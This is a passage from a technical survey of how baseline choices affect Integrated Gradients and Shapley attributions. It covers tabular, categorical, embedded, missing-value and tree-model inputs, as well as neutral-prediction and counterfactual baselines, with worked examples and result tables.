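Creating data with known correct attributions avoids replacement noise. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built three such tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 standardised columns and three classes. In the linear task, a weighted sum of five columns determines the class. The sparse task uses squares, products and waves of five columns, and the interaction task uses mostly products among six. In each task, the remaining columns are noise.

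The networks had four hidden layers. IG used the training mean as its baseline, and SHAP used 200 background rows. Katakam's method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the distance from the mean by a gradient filtered to keep only the directions in which gradients were large across the training data. The table shows the rank correlation with the true attributions (higher is better) and the share of attribution that went to noise columns (lower is better), averaged over four runs.

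| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707, 0.066 | 0.516, 0.244 | 0.534, 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642, 0.160 | 0.511, 0.409 | 0.466, 0.496 |
| IG | 0.559, 0.245 | 0.403, 0.453 | 0.432, 0.526 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521, 0.299 | 0.400, 0.461 | 0.431, 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696, 0.172 | 0.358, 0.619 | 0.230, 0.629 |

SHAP, which used sampled rows as its reference, beat IG, which used the mean, on both measures in all three tasks. The difference could come from the baselines or from how the two methods calculate their scores, because Katakam never varied the baseline within one method. Running IG from the mean and Expected Gradients with the same 200 rows would separate the effect of the baseline from that of the method.

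The "true" attributions contain a baseline too. In the linear task, they are each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, so a method that measures from any other point would score worse even if it explained the network perfectly. In the other two tasks, they are the gradient of the true formula times the input, which differs from IG. For example, suppose the score is ab + c, with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 2. Gradient × input gives 2 to each of the three features, while IG from zero gives 1, 1 and 2. IG would score worse on this benchmark, even though only its attributions satisfy completeness by adding up to the actual score of 4.

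Another problem with counting attribution to noise columns as an error is that the network may have used those columns. On the sparse and interaction tasks, it reached 100% accuracy on training data with partly random labels but only about 85% on new data, so it had probably memorised some rows with the help of the noise columns. If so, a faithful method should give those columns some attribution, and filtering it out may make the attributions match the true rule better but the network less well.

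Katakam also tested the methods' column rankings on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit card defaults, by replacing the top-ranked columns with their means and retraining the network. The methods were almost tied, with areas under the accuracy curve of 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit card data. The choice among these methods seems to matter little for an overall ranking of columns. This test also doesn't show the effect of the baseline, which stayed the same throughout.

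### The mean when most values are zero

Xie and Al-Moubayed used the mean of 100 training rows as the baseline for numeric columns containing the sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small described earlier. They chose the mean over zero because about 87% of these values are zero, and a zero baseline would give every inactive feature a score of exactly 0.

Suppose a feature is active in 13% of texts, with an average value of 2 when active. Its mean over all texts is 0.26. With this mean as the baseline, an inactive feature in a linear model with slope w scores −0.26w, so the attribution reflects its absence. However, thousands of inactive features then get small scores in every text. Zero also means "none" here, so the zero baseline is a good choice for a user who only wants to know which active features drove a prediction.

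With the mean baseline, attribution still detected deletions little better than chance. The reason can't be that inactive features score exactly zero, because with this baseline their scores are non-zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, but the baseline may also contribute. If deleting a word lowers the feature from 2 to 0, its score becomes −0.26w, the same as in any text that never contained the word. The average text is therefore the wrong comparison for finding a deletion. Using the original sentence as the baseline would give −2w, but it would also give the method the answer it is being tested on, which is why Xie and Al-Moubayed ruled it out for SHAP.

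## Categorical columns, missing entries and tree models

The mean of a numeric column can serve as its baseline, but a categorical column such as housing status has no mean, because "own", "rent" and "other" are labels without order or distance. The meaning of a baseline in such a column depends on how the analyst turns the labels into numbers.

### Integer codes

The simplest way to encode a categorical column is to number its categories, for example 0 for "own", 1 for "rent" and 2 for "other". A baseline of zero then stands for a homeowner, and every homeowner gets a housing score of 0. Haug and colleagues warn that code 0 in such a column doesn't represent absence, so a zero baseline makes the attributions meaningless.

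The order of the codes also affects the scores. Suppose a model adds an applicant's debt to the risk only for renters. The multiplier for debt is 0 at code 0 (homeowners), 1 at code 1 (renters) and 0 at code 2 ("other"), and it changes linearly between codes. An applicant has "other" housing and a debt of 10 thousand, and the baseline is a homeowner without debt. The output is 0 for both, and changing either column alone would leave it at 0. But the path from code 0 to code 2 passes through code 1, and the multiplier averages 0.5 along it, so IG gives debt a score of 5 and housing −5. If the analyst swaps the codes for "rent" and "other" and the model still makes the same predictions, the path no longer passes through "rent" and both scores are 0.

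Haug and colleagues kept integer-coded columns in their own experiments despite their warning, because leaving them out did not noticeably change the results of the removal tests. But those tests measure a classifier's accuracy over a whole dataset, so they are weak evidence about one person's housing score.

### One-hot columns and the intercept

One-hot encoding removes the arbitrary order by giving each category its own entry. For example, a linear model might have weights of 1, 2 and 4 for categories A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data. The categorical column's score is the sum of the scores of its three entries. The last column of the table shows how the score for a row in A changes when we add 10 to every weight and subtract 10 from the intercept.

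| Baseline | Row in A | Row in B | Row in C | Row in A, weights raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Category B | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 | −0.9 |

The two versions of the model make the same prediction for every possible row. To see why, write the model as F(x) = b + Σₖ wₖxₖ, where the xₖ are the one-hot entries, and add a constant c to each weight while subtracting it from the intercept b:

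F̃(x) = (b − c) + Σₖ (wₖ + c)xₖ = F(x) + c(Σₖ xₖ − 1)

A valid row has a single 1 among its entries, so they sum to 1 and the last term vanishes. No data could tell the two versions apart. But the column's score relative to a baseline x′ becomes

Σₖ (wₖ + c)(xₖ − x′ₖ) = Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ) + c(1 − Σₖ x′ₖ)

With the all-zero baseline, the score changes by c, so a suitable c can produce any score. For example, c = −4 changes category A's score from 1 to −3. If the baseline's entries sum to 1, the extra term is zero and the score stays the same. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent the problem, because it applies only to models that give the same output on every input, and these two models' outputs differ at (0, 0, 0).

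In practice, the value of c depends on how the model is trained. A penalty on large weights favours weights that sum to zero, which here means subtracting 7/3 from each. The all-zero baseline then gives category A an attribution of −1.33, which measures A against the unweighted average of the three categories, however rare some of them are. Some analysts instead drop one category's entry because the others determine it. All zeros is then a valid input, but it represents the dropped category.

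For nonlinear models, a baseline whose entries sum to 1 keeps the whole path among inputs that sum to 1, so the column's total score can't depend on how the model behaves on other inputs. It can still depend on blends such as half A and half B, which never occur in training. The scores of single entries can still depend on the model's behavior on inputs that don't sum to 1. With category B as the baseline, the entries for A and B score 1 and −2 under the original weights but 11 and −12 under the raised ones, while their sum is −1 in both cases. The user should therefore report the sum and ignore the single entries.

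### Category embeddings

Many networks replace each category with a learned embedding. PyHealth, a software library for explaining models of medical records, runs IG on these embeddings because interpolating between category codes can produce values that have no embedding. If padding is code 0 and type 2 diabetes is code 245, the point a quarter of the way from padding to diabetes is 61.25, which has no entry in the embedding table. PyHealth instead interpolates between the two embeddings and sums the attributions over their dimensions, as with words.

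A zero embedding vector has the same weakness as the all-zero one-hot baseline. Suppose the next layer computes We + b from an embedding e. Adding a vector v to every category's embedding and subtracting Wv from b leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the output at the zero vector. Attribution scores stay the same if the baseline is a real category's embedding, or a weighted average of embeddings with weights that sum to 1, because these baselines also move by v.

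Some transformers for tables build each token from two parts, one for the column and one for its value. *Beyond Attention* (Nelson, 2026) examines a model that diagnoses inflammatory bowel disease from the abundance of 1,662 gut microbes. Each token is T = S + A, where S identifies the species and A encodes its abundance. An all-zero baseline removes the species identity along with the abundance. Nelson instead keeps S and replaces A with A₀, the model's learned embedding for zero abundance. The difference between input and baseline is then A − A₀, so the score measures the effect of abundance alone.

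A₀ is a better baseline for the abundance part A than a vector of zeros. The model receives only the sum S + A, so adding a vector to every S and subtracting it from every A would leave every prediction unchanged. This shift would change the baseline that uses zeros, which is S alone, but not S + A₀.

In preliminary runs, Nelson found a much smaller completeness gap with S + A₀ than with all zeros, but reports no figures. A small gap is only weak evidence for a baseline. S + A₀ also has the usual blind spot, in that a species absent from a sample scores 0 even if its absence is a sign of disease.

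### "No code" in medical records

Patient records vary in how many codes they contain for diagnoses, tests and treatments, so a baseline needs a vector that stands for "no code". *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders, uses a row of padding tokens. PyHealth uses the code for "unknown" by default, although an example in its documentation describes the default as a zero baseline. These choices have the same drawbacks as [PAD] and [UNK] in text.

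*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a vector of zeros as its baseline. For laboratory tests, it scores the combined embedding of the test and its result, so the score mixes the effect of a doctor ordering the test with the effect of its result. Nelson's approach could separate the two by keeping the test's identity and replacing only the result.

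*Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) describes a model of hospital visits in which a zero vector means "no code". The padding embedding is fixed at zero, and the model represents each visit by averaging its codes, excluding padding. Shrinking a code's vector to zero still differs from removing the code. Suppose a visit has two codes with values 4 and 2 when the model averages them, giving 3. Removing the second code raises the average to 4, but shrinking it to zero while the model still counts it lowers the average to 2. If the output is the average, the second code's effect is -1 when measured by removal and +1 when measured by zeroing. An analyst who wants the effect of a missing diagnosis has to drop the code from the count as well.

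### Whether gradients exist for categories

Gradient attribution can be applied to a categorical column when the model looks up an embedding for each category. The model's output has a gradient with respect to that vector, just as a language model's output does with respect to a word's embedding, and IG turns this gradient into a score once the user picks a baseline vector. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient attribution as "undefined for categorical inputs". This is true of the labels themselves, since nothing lies between "own" and "rent", but the paper's own model uses an embedding for each category.

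Their claim is more reasonable for their method, which multiplies the gradient by the size of the input. A category has no size, and using its embedding instead would amount to measuring from the zero vector, which has the weakness described above. The claim also affects their results. They calculate a gradient score for numeric columns only and an attention score for all columns, rank the columns by the average of the two, and build rules from the top five. If a missing gradient score counts as zero, which the paper doesn't specify, categorical columns are at a disadvantage in the ranking.

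### Entries that are really missing

In all the cases so far, the value existed and the explainer simulated its absence. Other entries are missing from the data itself, because an applicant left a field blank or a doctor never ordered a test. A missing entry can itself be informative, since people may leave out an income that would count against them.

Many analysts fill missing entries with a typical value before training. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues, for example, use the median of the training data. If the baseline is also the median, a filled entry always gets an attribution of 0, and the explanation doesn't show that the input value was a guess.

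Another common approach adds an indicator column that is 1 when the entry is missing. The model then has a trained state for a blank, which looks like a ready-made baseline. Let the credit model of the previous section subtract 1 for a blank income:

F = 0.4z − m

where z is standardised income, set to 0 for blanks, and m is the indicator. The applicant who earns 40 thousand has z = −0.5 and m = 0. A tenth of applicants leave the field blank.

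| Baseline | z | m | Score for z | Score for m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average earner who answered | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Applicant who left it blank | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average over all applicants | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With the blank as the baseline, a below-average income scores 0.8, mostly because the applicant answered the question. This comparison suits someone deciding whether to disclose an income, but not someone who wants to know what the model would predict without any information about income, because a blank itself lowers the prediction. A blank that the model was trained on is neutral only if entries go missing at random.

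Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* that when a model accepts missing values in every column, there is a natural way to calculate Shapley values: mark the hidden columns as missing and run the model. This works only if the model has learned to handle rows with so many missing values.

### Blank columns in a tabular foundation model

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new training table and the rows to predict as input, and predicts in a single pass without changing its weights. It also accepts missing entries.

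The experiment used TabPFN to estimate another model's average prediction when only some of a row's columns are known, which these Shapley values require. The table shows the squared difference between that estimate and the other model's full prediction, averaged over rows and sets of columns. Lower is better, though even a perfect estimate would leave some error because the hidden columns affect the full prediction. The first three lines are for the default TabPFN 2.5, averaging eight passes. The last line doesn't use TabPFN.

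| Treatment of the hidden columns | Abalone (7 columns) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun TabPFN without them | 1.137 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| Mark as missing, with similar gaps in the training table | 1.191 | 0.156 | 0.150 |
| Mark as missing only in the row to predict | 6.501 | 0.449 | 0.245 |
| Fill in values at random, ignoring correlations | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 |

Marking columns as missing only in the row to predict worked worse than using random values on two of the three datasets. TabPFN accepts the marker but evidently doesn't handle it well when whole columns are blank. Olsen and Christensen suspect that its synthetic training tables rarely had such gaps. Putting similar gaps in the training table removed most of the error, which fits the finding that language models handle masked words better after training on masked texts.

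Rerunning TabPFN without the columns worked best, and also did best of the three in a simulation with known Shapley values. Most networks have to be trained again when a column is left out, but TabPFN needs only another pass over a smaller table. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) had already used this property to explain TabPFN's own predictions. By that paper's formulas, with 1,000 training rows, 1,000 rows to explain and 10 random fill-ins per set of columns, rerunning takes about a fifth as much computation as filling in.

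TabPFN can therefore treat a column as absent by removing it, but IG can't use this because a removed column has no vector for the path to start from. The user has to calculate Shapley values or leave out one column at a time instead. Exact Shapley values need a run for nearly every set of columns. Fourteen columns have 16,384 sets, and on a dataset of that size, Olsen and Christensen needed almost three days to explain 162 rows with the eight-pass version.

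Rerunning TabPFN without the income column also changes what the scores measure. The model can learn to rely more on occupation, so the change in its prediction shows what income adds to the other columns rather than how much the original prediction relied on income.

### Why IG gives zero on decision trees

Decision trees, and ensembles that add up the outputs of hundreds of them, are still common for tabular data. Suppose a tree predicts a default risk of 0.5 for incomes below 30 thousand. For higher incomes, it predicts 0.3 if the applicant's debt is over 10 thousand and 0.1 otherwise. The prediction for an applicant who earns 40 thousand and owes 20 thousand is 0.3, which is 0.2 lower than the prediction for a baseline of no income and no debt.

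Ordinary IG gives both columns an attribution of 0. A tree's output is flat everywhere except at its thresholds, where it jumps and has no gradient. The slope is zero at every point the software samples, so adding more points doesn't help. Completeness fails for the same reason as with the expert switching described earlier.

TreeIG, a Python package based on Ludger Hentschel's 2026 paper *TreeIG: Exact Integrated Gradients for Tree-Based Models*, solves this problem by finding every threshold the straight path crosses and crediting any jump there to the column the tree splits on. In the example, the path reaches a debt of 10 when income is only 20, and the risk stays the same because the tree does not use debt at that income. When income reaches 30, the risk drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Income therefore scores −0.2 and debt 0, which add up exactly to the change in risk.

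The baseline matters as much for trees as for networks. The three baselines below all have a predicted risk of 0.5.

| Baseline income | Baseline debt | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 28 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

With a baseline income of 28, the path crosses the income threshold first, while debt is still low. The risk drops to 0.1 and then rises to 0.3 when debt passes 10. The output at the baseline can't help choose between these baselines, because a tree gives the same output to everyone in the same group.

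In the last line, the path crosses both thresholds at once, so the order of crossing can't determine how to divide the jump between the features. Merrill and colleagues solved this case in 2019 with Generalized IG, which they designed for lending models. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes their rule, which divides such a jump by Shapley values. If income crosses first, it accounts for −0.4 and debt for 0.2. If debt crosses first, it accounts for 0 and income for −0.2. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −0.3 for income and 0.1 for debt.

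One-hot columns routinely cause simultaneous crossings. As the input moves from category B to category A, the entry for A rises from 0 to 1 while the entry for B falls from 1 to 0, so both are at 0.5 halfway along. If the tree's thresholds are at 0.5, every categorical column that differs from the baseline crosses at that point. Much of the result then depends on how the method divides the shared jump.

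Hentschel's method is therefore not the first to extend IG to trees. Generalized IG also covers combinations of trees and neural networks by applying ordinary IG between the jumps. Its proof requires each threshold to involve a single column, so the proof wouldn't cover expert switching in language models, where the router's decision depends on many coordinates.

TreeIG's exact version supports selected scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM models. It requires finite numeric inputs and doesn't support trees that split on sets of categories or send missing values down a separate branch, because neither kind of split has a threshold that a straight line could cross. One-hot encoding allows categorical columns to be used. For missing values, the analyst has to fill them in and add an indicator before training, then choose the indicator's baseline value. The package also has a numerical version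 for other tree models, but according to its documentation, a small completeness error doesn't prove that the individual scores are accurate. For example, if income and debt both cross their thresholds between two sampled points, the scores can add up to the correct total but be divided wrongly between the two features.

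## Baselines that give a neutral prediction

The baselines described so far represent absence with particular input values, such as a vector of zeros, a [MASK] token or an average income. Other researchers define absence by the output and treat an input as a baseline if the model's prediction for it is neutral. The 2017 paper on IG had already listed a near-zero score as one of its requirements for a baseline. Later researchers start from a neutral prediction and look for inputs that produce it.

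These proposals define the neutral output differently and use different inputs as baselines. The choice of inputs matters because many inputs can share a neutral output but give different attributions. In the decision-tree example, the three baselines all had a predicted risk of 0.5 but gave different attributions.

### The decision threshold

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines a neutral prediction as the value at which the user's decision changes. If a bank accepts applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5, the neutral prediction is a probability of 0.5, which is a logit of 0.

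Suppose the bank's model has the logit 0.6 + 0.4z₁ − 0.8z₂, where z₁ is standardised income and z₂ is standardised debt. Infinitely many combinations of income and debt give a logit of 0. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by requiring every feature to be equally favourable within its own distribution. Features that raise the output take their value at percentile p, and features that lower it take their value at percentile 1 − p. As p rises from 0 to 1, the output increases from its lowest possible value to its highest, so it must equal the neutral value at some p. The proof covers single-layer networks and features with continuous distributions.

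If both columns are normally distributed, the baseline is an income at the 31st percentile (z₁ = −0.5) and a debt at the 69th (z₂ = 0.5). An applicant with z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1 has a logit of −0.6, so the bank refuses the application. The attributions are −0.2 for income and −0.4 for debt, which add up to the applicant's shortfall from the threshold. These are easier to use than attributions from a zero-income baseline, because the applicant can see what kept the score below the threshold.

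For deeper networks, the method works backwards through the layers and produces many baselines instead of one. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card defaults with 23 columns. The neutral baseline was the only one for which the logit moved steadily to 0 in every dataset as they removed features. This would be expected if the test replaced the removed features with the baseline's own values, since that baseline is designed to have a logit of 0. They also replaced the top-scored features with averages and retrained the network. In this second test, baselines sampled from the training data did best on the synthetic datasets and the neutral baseline did best on the credit card data, so neither was clearly better at ranking features.

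### Maximum entropy

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, looks for the input that leaves a classifier most uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. It is highest when all classes have the same probability. Starting from some input, the method changes the features step by step in the direction that raises H, and the result serves as the baseline for every prediction of that model. With two classes, the maximum is at 50%, so every point on the decision boundary qualifies.

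Tan tested the idea on small artificial tables in which only some columns determined the class. He tried each constant value in the data's range as the baseline for all columns, and IG came closest to the correct attributions near the constant that gave the highest entropy. He then repeated the search on images of handwritten digits. The correct attributions for these are unknown, so he compared against the combined results of several explanation methods instead. The best constant was again near the entropy maximum. In two models whose maximum lay far from zero, the best constant shifted in the same direction but matched the maximum less closely. This is good evidence against using zero by default, but the image test only shows agreement with other explanation methods.

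Equal probabilities are a poor definition of neutral when the classes differ in size. If 1% of card payments are fraudulent, a model with no information about a payment should predict a 1% chance of fraud. A prediction of 50% is 50 times that rate and would mark the payment as suspicious. The search for a neutral baseline can also end at an input that resembles no real case, like the doctored microscope picture described earlier.

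*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) also derives baseline values from the model, but it trains them with a loss function. On income data, another method's baseline gave a large positive score to a capital gain of zero in a prediction of high income. The paper treats this as an error because a lack of capital gains shouldn't point to a high income.

### Canonical Integrated Gradients

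*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026), a working paper by the developer of the tree method in the previous section, defines the neutral prediction f₀ as the best prediction one can make knowing nothing about the case. This is the average outcome in regression and the frequency of each class in classification. For the card payments, it is 1%, or a logit of −4.6.

The neutral inputs are all inputs x′ with f(x′) = f₀. In a model with two features, they typically form a curve. Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG) is the average of the IG attributions from the neutral inputs, weighted by how common each one is in the data:

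CIGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, x′) | f(x′) = f₀]

Every baseline in this average has the output f₀, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f₀.

In practice, few rows or none have a prediction of exactly f₀, so the method uses rows that come close. Let rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − f₀ be the gap for training row j. The row gets a preliminary weight

qⱼ = exp(−½(rⱼ/τ)²) / Σₖ exp(−½(rₖ/τ)²)

This is called a kernel weight. The bandwidth τ determines how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows. Hentschel sets τ to a low percentile of the absolute gaps, such as the fifth.

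The weighted average prediction will usually still miss f₀ by a little. The next step therefore finds the smallest change to the weights, by a chi-square measure, that makes the average exactly neutral:

wⱼ = qⱼ × (1 − μ(rⱼ − μ)/σ²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gaps under the preliminary weights. For example, take three rows with gaps of −1, 0 and 2, and τ = 1.

| Gap | Preliminary weight | Corrected weight |
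|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Average gap | −0.19 | 0 |

If the formula makes a weight negative, a standard optimisation routine can find weights that are all zero or above. Setting the negative weight to zero instead would make the average no longer neutral. A solution exists only if f₀ lies between the model's lowest and highest predictions. The final attribution is Σⱼ wⱼ IGᵢ(x, xⱼ).

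The baselines are real rows, so each has valid categories and plausible values, unlike the invalid one-hot baselines in the previous section. However, the points between a baseline and the input are still blends of the two.

The definition of neutral is less settled than the word "canonical" suggests. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), a companion paper on Shapley values, uses the average logit instead of the logit of the average probability. If a model gives half of all cases a probability of 50% and the other half 1%, the average probability is 25.5%, but the average logit corresponds to 9.1%. The two papers' methods would therefore explain different gaps between the prediction and the neutral value for the same classifier.

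### The wrong gap and the wrong division

Hentschel illustrates the method with f(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and standard normal. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 1 + 1 = 2 and the average of x₂ is 0, so the neutral prediction is 2. The prediction at the mean input, (0, 0), is only 1. The difference comes from the squared term, whose average over the data is higher than its value at the mean input.

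The function has no interactions, so IG from a baseline (b₁, b₂) is simple:

IG₁ = (x₁ − 1)² − (b₁ − 1)²
IG₂ = x₂ − b₂

For an input of (3, 0), the prediction is 4, which is 2 above neutral. The three choices of baseline give these scores:

| Baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Expected Gradients | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CIG | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

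The mean baseline accounts for a rise from 1, but the neutral prediction is 2. Expected Gradients, which averages over random training rows, correctly measures the change from 2 but divides it between the features differently from CIG. Its scores differ from those of CIG by (−0.44, +0.44) for every input to this function.

Neutral inputs have an average x₂ of 0.44 because most inputs have x₁ near 0, where the squared term is about 1 and x₂ has to be about 1 to bring the prediction to 2. An input with x₂ = 0 is below that average.

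For any baseline or set of baselines, the total error relative to CIG is f₀ minus the average prediction at the baselines. Here the error is 1 for the mean input and 0 for Expected Gradients. Hentschel calls such errors bias, and more data won't remove them. But the term fits only if the user wants a comparison with neutral cases. Expected Gradients is correct for someone who wants to know how a prediction differs from that of a randomly chosen row.

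In this example, Expected Gradients also needs 3.83 times as many baselines as CIG for the same precision, because random rows differ more from one another than neutral rows do. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the median ratio was only 1.08.

### House prices in Ames

The Ames housing data cover 2,930 house sales with 80 features, which become about 290 columns after one-hot encoding. Hentschel trained a network on half the sales to predict the logarithm of the price and explained its predictions for the other half. The neutral prediction was 12.014. A baseline with every column set to its mean gave 11.948, a price about 6% lower. 1,000 random sales averaged 12.002.

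The methods largely agreed on which features matter overall. CIG's feature importances had a correlation of 0.996 with those from Expected Gradients and 0.995 with those from both the mean baseline and SHAP. The methods disagreed more on individual houses. Their attributions typically differed from CIG's by 15% to 16% of their overall size, and the most important feature differed for 17% to 20% of the houses. A developer can use any of these baselines to rank features, but the main reason a seller is given for a low estimate may depend on the baseline.

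CIG explained predictions for 1,000 houses in 1.5 seconds, compared with 18.7 for Expected Gradients. Most of the speedup comes from using 123 baselines instead of 1,000. Expected Gradients would also run faster with 123, and the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose. The correct attributions for these houses are unknown, so the results give no evidence that CIG is more faithful than the alternatives.

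The method is harder to apply to text, and none of Hentschel's examples use it. Neutral film reviews vary in length, and IG would blend each word of the input with the word at the same position in the neutral review. A language model also outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so hardly any text would be close to neutral on all of them. The difference between two answers' log-probabilities, as used for steering Llama, would be a more practical target because it is a single number.

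### A healthy version of the same patient

CIG compares every case with the same group of neutral cases. The method of Geiger and colleagues, described earlier, instead gives each patient a separate baseline, a generated healthy version of the patient's image called a counterfactual. The counterfactual must produce a near-neutral output for the disease, be a plausible image, and differ little from the original.

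They tested this on pressure recordings of the oesophagus (3,805 training samples and 80 evaluation cases), chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung (10,675 and 263), and brain scans with and without a tumour (3,126 and 277). The evaluation cases were all diseased, with the diseased region marked. Two kinds of generative model produced the healthy versions. An autoencoder compresses the image and adjusts the compressed version until the classifier rates the result as healthy. A diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes it while guiding the result towards the healthy class.

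The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside the marked region. Lower is better.

| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 50 random training samples | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 random healthy samples | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Average healthy sample | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual (autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
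| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The counterfactuals did better than using other healthy patients as baselines, so matching the individual patient seems to matter, but the improvement is modest. Even the best baseline for chest X-rays left 85% of the attribution outside the marked region, and a blurred copy of the X-ray scored 0.87, slightly better than the autoencoder's counterfactual.

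The autoencoder's baselines are also not neutral by the study's own definition. The search aims for 99% confidence that the patient is healthy. With two classes, that is a logit of −4.6 for disease, far from the 0 of an undecided classifier. The results therefore support comparing a patient with a healthy version of that patient, but provide little evidence about neutral predictions.

### What the concentration proof assumes

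Geiger and colleagues prove that a perfect counterfactual baseline assigns all attribution to the diseased features. The baseline equals the input on every other feature, so those features score 0 and the scores of the diseased features add up to the whole change in output.

The proof relies on IG's blind spot, but it would hold for any baseline that copies part of the input. It assumes that the generator has changed exactly the features that cause the prediction. Suppose an X-ray classifier has learned to rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. If the healthy version keeps the label, the label scores 0 however much the classifier depends on it, and a developer looking for such faults will miss this one. Leaving out the label would even improve the attribution map's score for overlap with the marked region.

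A further result covers imperfect counterfactuals. If c is the perfect counterfactual and b is the baseline in use, then

‖IG(x, b) − IG(x, c)‖ ≤ (½L‖x − c‖ + G) × ‖b − c‖

where L limits how fast the gradient can change and G limits its size. A baseline closer to the perfect one therefore has a lower ceiling on its error, although its actual error may still be larger. The result requires a gradient without jumps, which rules out decision trees and ordinary ReLU networks.

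To test this, Geiger and colleagues inserted artificial tumours into healthy brain scans, so that the original scans were perfect counterfactuals. As they moved the baseline away from the original scan, the attributions gradually became worse.

In tabular data, a refused applicant can have several equally neutral counterfactuals. The applicant in the bank example, with z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1, reaches the threshold if income rises to z₁ = 0.5 or if debt falls to z₂ = 0.25. With the higher income as the baseline, income scores −0.6 and debt 0, and with the lower debt as the baseline, the two scores are swapped. The column to which the refusal is attributed therefore depends on which counterfactual the program generates. An earlier study of medical records combined IG with counterfactual baselines but, as Geiger and colleagues point out, did not compare them with any other baseline.

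### Neutral outputs from features that cancel

The features of an input with a neutral prediction may carry strong signals that cancel, as in the text example with a baseline of 3, 0 and −3. A sentiment classifier may give a neutral score both to a plot summary without opinions and to a review that calls the acting brilliant and the script unbearable. If the mixed review is the baseline for another text with "brilliant" in the same position, that word gets an attribution of 0.

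Hentschel's function predicts 2, apart from rounding, for each input below. The table shows the average scores over the whole population when each input is the only baseline.

| Neutral baseline | Average score for x₁ | Average score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.62, 1.62) | 1.62 | −1.62 |
| (−0.62, −0.62) | −0.62 | 0.62 |
| (−0.37, 0.14) | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| (3, −2) | −2 | 2 |

At (3, −2), the squared term is 4, which cancels the x₂ value of −2. The neutral output makes the two scores add up to the same total in every line, but the individual scores can vary, even in sign.

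In the companion paper, Hentschel uses a similar result to criticise single neutral points. In his example, a single neutral point gave average scores of 1.68 and −1.62, while 101 real rows near the neutral prediction gave 0.62 and −0.56. The single-point scores match a baseline near (1.62, 1.62), where both features are at the same percentile, as in the method of Izzo and colleagues. But the same percentile rule also leads to (−0.62, −0.62), which is closer to the centre of the data and reverses the signs of both scores. The example is a little unfair to their method because the function isn't monotonic in x₁, so their guarantee doesn't apply.

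Averaging over real rows reduces the problem when the cancelling combinations are rare. An input near (3, −2) is about 600 times less common than one near (−0.37, 0.14), so it hardly affects CIG. But if high earners in a bank's data also tend to have high debts, many neutral applicants will have one strong point in their favour and another against them. CIG would then compare a new applicant with these people, who are realistic and have average predictions. They don't represent an applicant about whom the model has no information, because it has a lot of information about them.

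### Why refused rather than accepted

A neutral prediction is a suitable reference for explaining why a prediction differs from the average. A refused applicant may want to know something else, which requires a different reference group. The table uses the earlier applicant, with z₁ = −1, z₂ = 1 and a logit of −0.6. It gives each group's averages to one decimal place, on the assumption that income and debt are independent and normally distributed. Because the model is linear, the scores can be calculated from these averages alone.

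| Reference group | Average z₁ and z₂ | Score for income | Score for debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0, 0 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −1.2 |
| Applicants at the threshold | −0.3, 0.6 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.6 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.48 | −1.12 | −1.6 |

Debt is the main reason in each line, but it is more than twice as important as income in the comparison with accepted applicants and only slightly more important at the threshold.

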